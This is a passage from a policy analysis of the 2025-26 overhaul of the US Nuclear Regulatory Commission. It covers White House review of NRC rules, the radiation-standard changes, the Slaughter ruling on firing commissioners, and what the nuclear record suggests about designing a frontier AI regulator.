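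OIRA has become much quicker since then. By September 2026 it had finished reviewing three NRC rules it received in 2025, each of which took at least 117 days. The 17 it received and finished in 2026 took about 47 days on average. A proposal to speed up reviews of reactors the government had already tested took only 11 days. However, an obscure rule on credit ratings had been under review for almost a year.

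According to the Alliance, OIRA has taken an average of 70 days to review an NRC rule, while the public has had an average of 30 days to comment. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Alliance and wants more reactors built, complained to Camacho that the administration was adding steps that slowed the work "while cutting short" the opportunity for experts and companies to comment. Former NRC chairman Stephen Burns said the process had become less transparent. The loss of transparency matters even if OIRA changes very little, because outsiders can't tell which parts of a draft came from the NRC's engineers and which came from the White House.

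### What the May order asked for

Trump's second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Executive Order 14300, 2025), set a goal of raising the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Trump accused the NRC of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" instead of "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy.

Trump interpreted the mission statement that Congress required in the ADVANCE Act as including "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and told the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and security benefits when it licenses reactors. His version is closer to a dual mandate than the wording Congress chose.

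The 18-month limit applies to decisions on building and running any new reactor, and runs from the first required step. The NRC gets one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep operating. It can pause these deadlines only if the applicant fails to do its part. To enforce the limits, Trump told the NRC to cap the hourly fees it can recover for each review.

The cap is sensible because it makes the NRC bear some of the cost of a reviewer's extra questions, but staff may stop asking questions when the money runs out. In principle the NRC could meet a deadline by refusing the licence, since the order requires only a decision, but it probably won't do that often because it is under instructions to help quadruple nuclear capacity.

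Trump also told the NRC to:

- set a high bar for demanding design changes after construction has started
- create a process for licensing small reactors in large numbers
- shorten public hearings and consider longer licence renewals
- make its safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks"

Limiting changes during construction may be the best of these demands, given how much such changes cost in the 1970s. Concentrating on credible risks sounds equally reasonable, but regulators often misjudge which risks are credible, as the NRC did with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

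Trump ordered the NRC to do all this with fewer staff, though he allowed some offices to grow, including the one that licenses new reactors. At least 20 officials were to draft the new rules. The NRC had to plan its reorganization with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led.

### New people at the top

When Trump took office in January 2025, the NRC had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. He made one of the Republicans, David Wright, chairman. On 13 June, the White House fired Christopher Hanson by email. Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had criticized cuts to the federal workforce, called the dismissal illegal, though the Supreme Court's ruling a year later has probably weakened that claim.

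The other Republican, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer, giving family reasons. She had seemed a natural ally of the administration because she had long wanted the NRC to relax rules she thought excessive. According to Camacho, who relies on anonymous sources, she attended a White House meeting with Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Adam Blake, a former solar executive who represented DOGE at the NRC. The president's head of personnel made it clear there that Wright was in charge. Two people said Caputo was furious afterwards, but also that she resented not becoming chairman.

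If the account is right, the dispute was about who ran the agency rather than how strict it should be. The dispute would also show that a commissioner can agree with a president's policy and still object to taking orders from the department that promotes nuclear power.

Hanson's dismissal made it easier for one member to use a pocket veto, because the NRC had only three commissioners for most of the second half of 2025. Two more Republicans, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, joined in December, giving Republicans a three-to-two majority. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026.

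The changes among the staff were at least as large. The NRC lost more than 10 per cent of its employees in Trump's first year, about a third of them through government-wide buyouts. The agency fired its executive director, the most senior member of the staff. Its general counsel resigned and was replaced by David Taggart, who had just been acting general counsel at the Department of Energy (DOE). Taggart and the new executive director sit on a steering committee with Seth Cohen, a DOE legal adviser. The committee proposes changes to the regulations and presses the commissioners to act on them.

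Two DOE officials told Camacho that Blake had never instructed commissioners how to vote on a particular case. But three current officials said the NRC now made major decisions only with the consent of DOE or the White House. Both accounts could be true, since a commissioner who expects to lose their seat may comply without being told how to vote.

### Would the NRC rubber-stamp the government's own reactors?

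In the May order, Trump called for a faster approval path for reactor designs that DOE or the Defense Department had tested successfully. The NRC would review only the new risks from commercial use and wouldn't reopen questions that those departments had settled. It would then rely on safety findings from DOE, which also promotes reactors.

In September 2025 David Wright told a Senate committee that Cohen had told him at a June meeting that the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" what the two departments approved. Wright said he had answered, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had misdescribed the remark, and that Cohen had proposed putting NRC staff into DOE's process so that both agencies could review a design at the same time.

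The NRC's later actions fit the milder version better. In January 2026 it issued guidance that lets its staff observe a developer's work with the other departments, ask questions and comment on safety. The final rule followed in October. According to the NRC, it lets an applicant cite an earlier DOE or military authorization as evidence that a design works. The applicant must still explain how that evidence meets each NRC requirement and account for any differences in the design, site or hazards.

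This is much narrower than what Trump asked for, at least as written. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints an agency announcement, reports that the NRC received 136 comments on the proposal and clarified the applicant's responsibility in response. Burns had called the January guidance a "good thing" but said the real test would be how the NRC handled a design that DOE had approved. A good test would be a case in which NRC staff disagreed with DOE about something expensive.

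### How much radiation is too much?

The scientific dispute over the order is about small doses of radiation. Large doses clearly cause cancer, and much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, among whom the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Below roughly 100 millisieverts (the unit adjusts for how harmful different kinds of radiation are), chance and small biases in the data hide any effect. The NRC allows a worker to receive 50 millisieverts a year, so regulators have to set limits where the evidence is weakest.

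They do so with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which extends the line from the large doses straight down to zero. Suppose that exposing 10,000 people to 100 millisieverts each would cause 50 extra cancer deaths. Under the model, 1 millisievert each would cause half a death. About 2,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study of the group could detect the extra half a death or rule it out.

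If every dose carries some risk, staying under a legal limit still leaves some harm that a company could have prevented. The NRC therefore also requires companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If the cost is reasonable, a plant might have to add shielding or shorten a worker's shift even though the worker's dose is already legal.

Trump's order called both ideas flawed and told the NRC to reconsider them. The NRC responded with a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, in which it rejected the criticism of the science. It called its existing standards science-based and kept the linear model, while admitting that nobody knows how cautious the model is at low doses. It also kept the basic dose limits but proposed removing ALARA.

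The NRC had defended ALARA only five years earlier, in 2021, when it rejected three petitions to drop both the model and the principle. The petitions relied partly on the theory that small doses are good for people. The NRC said then that ALARA required companies to take reasonable measures but didn't require them to get doses down to the absolute minimum, and it still says so. But it now argues that companies can't tell when they have done enough, and that inspectors may enforce the principle inconsistently.

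Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that Nieh compared ALARA to a second traffic rule that tells drivers to go "as slow as reasonably achievable" on a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour. Most US states do have a similar rule, which forbids driving faster than conditions reasonably allow, whatever the posted limit. The NRC also already has a dollar figure for how much it is worth spending to avoid a given dose, and it complains that companies often spend far more. It could have kept the principle and told companies to stop at that figure.

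The NRC's press release *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that the dose limits "remain unchanged". The proposed rule is a little looser than that suggests, because workers could exceed some annual limits if they stayed within a multi-year limit, and the NRC could allow higher public doses case by case.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* argues that the NRC still accepts the science but has dropped the conclusion that follows from it. The American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) reports that Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois who ran DOE's nuclear office under President Biden, had warned in January that weakening radiation rules without new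 evidence would not speed up nuclear power.

The NRC's own figures support Huff's point about speed. The agency expects the new rule to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, plus other benefits it couldn't quantify. Even if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. The two new reactors at Vogtle cost $35 billion. ALARA may well be a nuisance, and designers may save more than the estimate suggests, but it is hard to believe that ALARA kept utilities from building reactors.

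In January 2026, Secretary Wright dropped ALARA from DOE's own rules. His memo said the change would "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's standards. The NRC resisted DOE and the White House on the science but then adopted most of the policy they wanted. It seems the NRC can still state its technical judgement but has less freedom to act on it.

### The rewrite against its timetable

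In Executive Order 14300, Trump gave the NRC nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to finish them. In March 2026, after the first deadline had passed, NRC officials said they were on target for the second, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September they had given up on meeting the second deadline for most of the important rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule, lists 28 rules under the order, 15 of which are planned to be final in 2027.

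| What Trump ordered | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for the whole rewrite | 23 February 2026 | Missed: the NRC published nearly all of them between March and September |
| Final rules for the whole rewrite | 23 November 2026 | Missed: more than half planned for 2027 |
| Caps on fees | Same | In force for some fees since August 2026 |
| Path for designs tested by DOE or the military | Same | Final rule in October 2026 |
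| Shorter hearings | Same | Final rules in April and November 2026 |
| High-volume licensing of small reactors | Same | Proposed in May 2026, final rule planned for January 2027 |
| New radiation standards | Same | Proposed in July 2026, final rule planned for February 2027 |
| New licensing, siting and oversight rules | Same | Main proposal in July 2026, final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Smaller role for the reactor safety committee | None | Rule published in November 2026, in force from February 2027 unless serious objections arrive |

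White House review explains only a small part of the delay. The NRC didn't send OIRA its radiation and main reactor-licensing proposals until 20 May 2026, three months after it should have published them, and OIRA reviewed each for 41 days. The amount of work is a more likely cause. The reactor proposal alone covers everything from choosing a site to dismantling the plant, and the agency was losing staff while writing it. In September the NRC added another broad proposal on licensing and oversight, mainly to cut old requirements and give existing plants more flexibility (Newsroom America).

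Missing the dates has no legal consequence, because Trump's order gives nobody a right to enforce it. The delay may even have done some good. The public got only 46 days to comment on the 553-page main reactor proposal, and finishing by November would have left the NRC less than three months to read the comments, revise the rule and send it back to OIRA.

The hearing rules came closer to the timetable. In April the NRC gave itself more flexibility over hearings that the law requires even when nobody objects to a licence (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026). The November rule covers contested hearings. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, puts the new target for most of these at 11 to 13.5 months. The evidence stage, which could take nine months or more, should last about four. The NRC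 hasn't changed what an applicant must prove, but neighbours with few lawyers will have to prepare their case while the technical review is still under way.

The rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a bigger loss for a smaller gain. The committee had started cutting its own work a year earlier, as its notice for a November 2025 meeting shows. Under the new rule, it will no longer automatically review licence renewals, which could affect 85 reactors. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, welcomes this as the end of a bottleneck. But Gayed reports that each renewal would save 87.5 hours of review, about two weeks of one person's time, and $23,000 in travel.

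The committee will also need the commissioners' permission to start a general safety study. According to Gayed, the NRC thinks some of the committee's powers went beyond the law, including the committee's right to an answer from the agency within 90 days when it proposes new rules. That right resembles the main concession the committee won after Three Mile Island.

The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, and it is reasonable for the experts to concentrate on unfamiliar designs. But the worst corrosion found at an American reactor was at Davis-Besse, an ordinary plant that had run for more than twenty years. The NRC also chose a shortened procedure meant for changes it considers noncontroversial. That seems the wrong category for a cut to this panel, which Congress strengthened after the AEC hid the panel's doubts about the Fermi reactor.

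### Needless delay, or lost protection?

Supporters of the overhaul can point to results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release for the order's first anniversary, *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026), lists licence renewals for 18 reactors, approval to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and a renewal for the Robinson plant in under 12 months. Nieh called Trump's order "the catalyst". Congress had been asking the NRC to move faster since 2019, but it took a president who could set deadlines and replace people to get the agency working on more than two dozen rules at once.

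The most prominent result is TerraPower's permit to build an advanced reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 and waited about two years. That is quick by the NRC's old standards but longer than the order's 18 months, and more than half of the wait came before Trump signed the order. The company still needs an operating licence. Greenwald thinks the White House arrived believing the NRC was the problem, then discovered that it was already getting faster.

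The speed doesn't matter to critics such as former chairman Allison Macfarlane, who told Camacho that an agency that takes instructions from the White House and other departments isn't independent, and that this affects public safety. No reactor has had an accident because of the changes, but an accident would be unlikely within eighteen months, and most of the reactors the new rules are for don't exist yet. The early evidence has to come from how the NRC makes decisions, and the critics have a strong case on that point: a dismissed commissioner, DOE officials on the steering committee, private negotiations over draft rules and a weaker expert panel.

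Adam Stein makes a useful argument that the NRC was never wholly independent, and earlier Republican presidents also had Republican majorities on the commission. But earlier presidents had to keep the commissioners they appointed. Hanson's dismissal gave the remaining commissioners a reason to consider what the White House would think of each vote, and the White House can now tell them through OIRA.

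The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, blames the loosening on AI companies' demand for electricity. There is good evidence that this demand was one of the causes. Trump named AI in the order's first paragraph as an industry that nuclear energy could power, and in its radiation proposal the NRC cited global competition in AI as a reason for urgency. Camacho also describes venture capitalists close to Trump pressing for faster permits. But Congress had wider aims when it passed its two laws on faster licensing, and complaints about the NRC's slowness are decades older than the data centers. AI's demand for power probably explains the hurry better than it explains the choice of rules. It is a poor reason to revise a radiation standard, because a shortage of electricity doesn't change how much harm a small dose does.

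The first results of what Edwin Lyman called an experiment are limited, but they are not encouraging for those who blamed regulation. Gayed notes that shares in NuScale and Oklo fell by about 70 per cent between January and the start of December 2026, though share prices fall for many reasons. When the NRC published the ACRS rule in November, it had received no applications under Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors.

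## Can Congress still insulate a regulator from the president?

Neither the NRC's statute nor Supreme Court precedent supported President Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Hanson in June 2025. A year later the Court overruled that precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), so Congress can probably no longer stop a president from firing the people who run a regulator. It can still slow down what a president wants to do and make some of it illegal.

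### The precedent behind the commissions

William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described it to newspapers as "an instrument of oppression". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal, so he asked Humphrey to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

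Roosevelt had good reason to expect to win. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court had let President Wilson dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it. But in 1935 the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that a postmaster did purely executive work, while the FTC filled in the details of a law for Congress ("quasi-legislative" work) and helped courts decide cases ("quasi-judicial" work), so it exercised no part of the president's power. They also thought that officials can't be relied on to act independently of someone who can fire them at will.

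Congress took the decision as permission to protect other regulators from removal. Within weeks the House added similar protection to its bill for the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress later gave members of the AEC and the NRC the same protection Humphrey had.

The claim that the FTC had no executive power was always the weak point, since the agency investigated companies and brought charges against them. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce a law is executive work, and in 1983 that writing binding rules under a statute is too. In 2020 it refused to let Congress protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired at will by the president. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested then that Congress could solve the problem by putting several people in charge, but in 2026 he wrote the opinion that ruled out that solution.

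### How the majority reached its result

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025. He accused her of no fault and told her that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Roberts's argument has five steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. Its drafters had seen state governors share power with councils, and rejected that model partly because a group can hide who is to blame.
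2. No president can carry out every law alone, so he needs officers to help him. If they could use his power against his wishes, he would no longer control it, so he must be able to dismiss them.
3. The first Congress agreed in 1789. When it created the first departments, it removed a clause allowing the president to dismiss the Secretary of Foreign Affairs, because the clause implied that this power was Congress's to give.
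4. *Humphrey's Executor* made an exception only for agencies without executive power, and later decisions left almost no agency that fits the description. The Court overrules whatever else remains of it.
5. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. All of that is executive, so its members must answer to the president.

The fourth step is the strongest. Few lawyers today would say that an agency able to fine companies has no executive power, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor didn't say so in her dissent. The third step is more doubtful. Sotomayor argued that the first Congress settled only whether the president had a power of removal, and never voted on whether Congress could limit it. Roberts replied that Congress cannot limit a power the Constitution gives the president. He could quote James Madison, who said the same during the debate, but a statement by one member is weaker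 evidence than a vote would have been.

Sotomayor argued that because the Constitution contains no rule about dismissing officials, the question should be left to Congress and the presidents who sign its laws. For more than a century, they had agreed that some work should be kept at a distance from party politics, and her first example was nuclear energy. She valued accountability to the president, but also continuity and impartiality, and thought that elected politicians should decide how to balance them. She called the Court's reversal a "bait and switch" because Congress had created dozens of agencies relying on what the Court promised in 1935.

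Long practice did not persuade Roberts, who pointed out that Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law by 1983 and the Court struck them down anyway. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had used a similar device to hold up the AEC's contracts. His point answers the argument from long practice, but not the complaint that Congress might have given these agencies less power if it had known who would end up with it.

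### A power that is hard to take back

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, took that complaint seriously. In *Slaughter* he described what he called a ratchet effect. Congress can give power to an agency by a simple majority if the president signs the bill. To take the power back, Congress must pass another law, which a president who now controls the agency will probably veto, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of each chamber.

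He also thought the powers would be more valuable together than separately. A company that escapes one agency's investigation may still face a new rule from a second agency and a hearing before a third, and all three agencies answer to the same White House.

The Court left the agencies in place. Roberts mentioned in a footnote that the Court usually strikes out an unconstitutional removal clause and keeps the rest of the statute. Sotomayor objected that this produces a government Congress never meant to create.

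Gorsuch would have judges limit how much lawmaking Congress can delegate and how many disputes agencies can judge for themselves. Congress never defined "adequate protection" for the NRC, so a court that adopted his approach might question whether Congress had decided enough. The NRC could then lose some of its authority to set safety standards soon after losing its independence.

### Does the ruling cover the NRC?

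The Court's holding formally covers only the FTC's members, but Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The NRC very likely fits that description, because it writes binding rules, decides whether companies may build reactors, and fines those that break its requirements.

Lawyers differ mainly in how confidently they say the decision applies to the NRC. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) includes the NRC among the commissions whose members now serve at the president's pleasure. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes similar removal clauses as on "precarious legal footing". As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the NRC's clause since the decision. A dismissed commissioner who relied on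 the clause would very probably lose, as would the head of any new agency with similar powers, including one for AI.

The one exception so far is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, a five-justice majority held that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause, because the national banks of 1791 and 1816 had been similarly free of presidential control. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow, but that describes only the ground on which Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, won her case, which was that Trump had not let her answer his accusations before firing her.

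The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) infers that other agencies may also need a precedent from the founding era. Nuclear regulation has none. Congress also could not be sure of insulating reactor licensing by moving it to the Fed, because the majority in *Cook* declined to suggest that the Fed could take on regulatory work remote from monetary policy.

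### Terms, parties and votes

Congress can still set five-year terms, but they now give a regulator much less insulation from the president. As the Supreme Court explained in *Cook*, a term without protection from removal limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee that the official will serve that long. A new president used to wait about two and a half years to fill a third seat on the NRC, but can now create the vacancies on his first day. A former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, sees no reason to think that only Trump will remove commissioners this way, and warns that dismissals may become normal whenever the White House changes hands.

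The cap of three commissioners from one party has a similar problem, since a president can satisfy it by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. Trump did that at the FTC, which had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled. He has not gone as far at the NRC, where he dismissed one of the three Democrats.

Quorum rules can help protect a regulator from the president. The NRC cannot act with fewer than three commissioners present, so a president who fires too many of them also prevents it from issuing licences he wants. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums and supermajority voting among the options Congress still has. Suppose a new president inherits two commissioners who support him and three who don't. The table shows what he could achieve by firing opponents before the Senate confirms any replacements, under the present rule and under a rule requiring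 four votes.

| Opponents dismissed | Commissioners left | Present rule: majority of those attending, quorum of three | Alternative: four votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two supporters, three opponents | Supporters need one opponent's vote | Supporters need two opponents' votes |
| One | Two supporters, two opponents | Supporters need one opponent's vote if all attend | Supporters need both opponents' votes |
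| Two | Two supporters, one opponent | Supporters win, if the opponent attends | Commission cannot act |
| Three | Two supporters | Commission cannot act | Commission cannot act |

Under the present rule, the president's best choice is to fire two opponents and hope that the third attends. Under the alternative, firing any commissioner would weaken his position until the Senate fills the seat. Congress would have to require a fixed four votes rather than a share of the members present. Otherwise, a president with three supporters on the commission could fire every opponent and win each vote three to nothing.

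Both rules constrain only a president who wants the agency to act. A president who wanted to stop new reactors could fire three commissioners and nominate no replacements.

The Research Service warns that such rules may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. The NRC had only three commissioners from mid-2016 to mid-2018 and again for most of the second half of 2025, so a four-vote rule would have stopped every commission decision in both periods. Congress could limit the damage by requiring four votes only when commissioners want to relax a safety standard or approve a design over the written objections of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

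It is also uncertain how the Court would treat a rule written to give the other party a veto. The Research Service notes that the justices have never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, but such a rule would be a more targeted restriction than most.

Senate confirmation is the safest device, because it is in the Constitution. Senators can refuse a nominee they consider unqualified or too compliant, and can deny the commission a quorum by confirming nobody. According to the Research Service, Congress could also require confirmation for more junior officers, which at the NRC might include the executive director. But the Senate can't stop the president from removing anyone, and it can be as partisan as he is, as Truman found with his AEC nominations in 1948.

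### Standards, experts, judges and money

A president who fires a commissioner for refusing to approve a reactor still can't repeal the legal requirement that the reactor be safe. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Rowell and Mathews urge the NRC to treat its statutes as its "backbone". They take some comfort from *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The president's reading of a statute should therefore carry less weight in court than inside the agency, where Trump's February 2025 order made it binding on staff.

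The vagueness of "adequate protection" is again the difficulty, because it leaves the regulator to decide how much risk is acceptable. Judges could much more easily enforce a numerical limit on a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown. Congress could write more of the NRC's safety goals into law, but it would then have to amend the law whenever the engineering changed.

Mandatory expert review also survives only if Congress has written it into law. The Atomic Energy Act establishes the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, so the rule that Newsroom America reported in November could narrow the committee's work but not abolish the committee. The powers it lost were mostly ones the NRC had granted by regulation and could therefore withdraw.

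Congress might be able to protect members of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) from dismissal. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist it with its own functions, and he distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. A panel that published its findings and reported to Congress would have a fair claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if Congress also gave the panel the power to start a safety rule, which the Kemeny Commission proposed in 1979. Even purely investigative bodies may not be safe, since Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies at risk. For now, the NRC's commissioners appoint the ACRS's members, so a president who controls the commissioners can gradually replace the members too.

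Courts can still overturn an unlawful licence, as the D.C. Circuit overturned the AEC's environmental rules in 1971. But someone has to sue, and judges review a decision only after the agency has made it. Rowell and Mathews add that judges don't examine every part of a licensing decision as closely as they do a legal question, and that a judge without technical training may be no better than a president at weighing one safety feature against another.

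After *Slaughter*, funding an agency through fees could weaken it. Letting the NRC spend its licensees' fees without an appropriation would once have protected it from senators like Pete Domenici. Now it would mostly help the president, who could give the commissioners orders while Congress could no longer withhold their money. Gorsuch singled out appropriations as a tool that Congress still has for influencing how the president uses these powers, so this seems a bad time to give it up.

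It is less clear whether Congress can insulate the NRC's staff. Adam Stein thinks their independence matters more to safety than the commissioners' does, and the majority in *Slaughter* did not discuss civil servants. Sotomayor saw no obvious reason why the majority's logic would not extend to junior officials, since they also exercise some executive power. Presidents also have a more direct route. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that removes the usual protection against dismissal from tens of thousands of additional government jobs, including some in independent agencies. If the engineers who write safety evaluations lose that protection, most of the devices above will matter less, because the commissioners, the ACRS and the courts all depend on what the staff put in the file.

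### Is a nuclear accident more likely now?

Rowell and Mathews think a nuclear accident is likely unless others do more to prevent one. They say the NRC was already struggling with unfamiliar reactor designs and new legislation before it lost its protection from a president who wants faster licences. They also argue that, after decades of relying on a cautious regulator, many companies no longer have the training to judge risks for themselves.

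They suggest several substitutes for independence. The NRC's own officials should avoid giving the president what they guess he wants before he asks for it, and remember that another president will come. Companies should invest in their own risk analysis, and insurers should charge more to those that can't show they have. Congress should clear up ambiguities in the NRC's statutes and hold more hearings.

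They don't estimate how much the risk has risen, and nobody could calculate that from a single year. They seem right that it has risen, because removing a safeguard can hardly make reactors safer unless it improves something else. The substitutes for that safeguard are uneven. FirstEnergy had a strong financial reason to look after its Davis-Besse plant, but the reactor lid still corroded almost all the way through. Insurers are a better substitute, since they lose money when they misjudge a plant. But their policies limit what they pay, so they have much less reason to care about damage above that limit than about how likely an accident is.

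The case against insulating regulators is that accountability improves regulation. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* describes the old commissions as an "odd corner of the administrative state", outside the ordinary chain of responsibility to the president. Presidential control gives voters someone to blame for a bad rule and lets White House reviewers question a cost that a specialist agency has stopped noticing. Roberts added that commissions free of the president's politics were still subject to other politics, and Domenici's threat is a good example.

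This argument is most persuasive about delay. Voters could do nothing when the NRC's commissioners were slow to vote, but a president who can dismiss commissioners can hurry them up, and he will have trouble blaming anyone else if he doesn't. The argument is less persuasive about safety, because a president can take credit for a new reactor long before anyone discovers a weakness in its design.

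## How well does the nuclear record fit a regulator for frontier AI?

The AEC and the NRC are good guides to the pressures a frontier AI regulator would face, but not to how fast it would have to work. Few current American proposals would create a body like either of them. Most would instead put testing inside a cabinet department or rely on audits.

### Who has proposed what

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. But the IAEA checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can't license or close a reactor, so the NRC is closer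 to what Altman described. In May 2025, however, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for releases would be disastrous for America's lead.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the 2023 hearing, published a framework that September with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. It comes closer than any other proposal to an NRC for AI. It would have created an independent oversight body to license and audit companies building the most sophisticated general-purpose models, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's own staff.

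Two years later the same senators introduced a much weaker bill. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme, within 90 days according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training (PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). A developer that refused could not legally deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but one that took the tests and did badly could still deploy. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the Department of Energy would get no new money and no formal regulatory authority, though it expects the programme to turn into regulation. Each year the department would recommend to Congress how the government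 should oversee such systems.

The practical case for DOE is that its laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and people used to handling weapons secrets. But the department also promotes AI, most visibly through the Genesis Mission, its campaign since November 2025 to use AI in science. The testers would work for a secretary who wants the technology to succeed and whom the president can dismiss at any time.

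Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, take the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as their model. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that a country with a great-power rival needs clear, centralized rules that encourage commercial development. They praise the Act for putting the new industry under a single federal regulator, the AEC. They have a point about central rules, since a company that trains one model for the whole country would struggle to follow fifty different safety laws. But their proposal is close to a dual mandate, and Congress abolished the AEC twenty years after giving it one.

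Congress produced several more proposals in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits of the leading labs twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. An audit can embarrass a lab but doesn't by itself stop the lab from releasing a model. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). By September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925.

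The strongest power is in a Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. According to a Reuters report, the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (summarized in Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

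| Proposal | Independent of the president? | Could it stop a model? | Would it also promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Not specified | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence | No |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Yes | Yes, by refusing a licence | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | No, part of DOE | Only if the developer refuses testing | DOE already does |
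| De La Bruyère and Picarsic, November 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Undecided | Yes, for certain models | Depends on which agency runs the tests |

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, even the "yes" in the second column is doubtful. That doubt matters more than usual for an AI regulator because President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

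Solender also reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House, as it did in November. The obvious nuclear precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It gave Congress some members who understood the subject, as Lieu's committee would, but it also came to treat the AEC's programme as its own.

### Does the government's present tester have a dual mandate?

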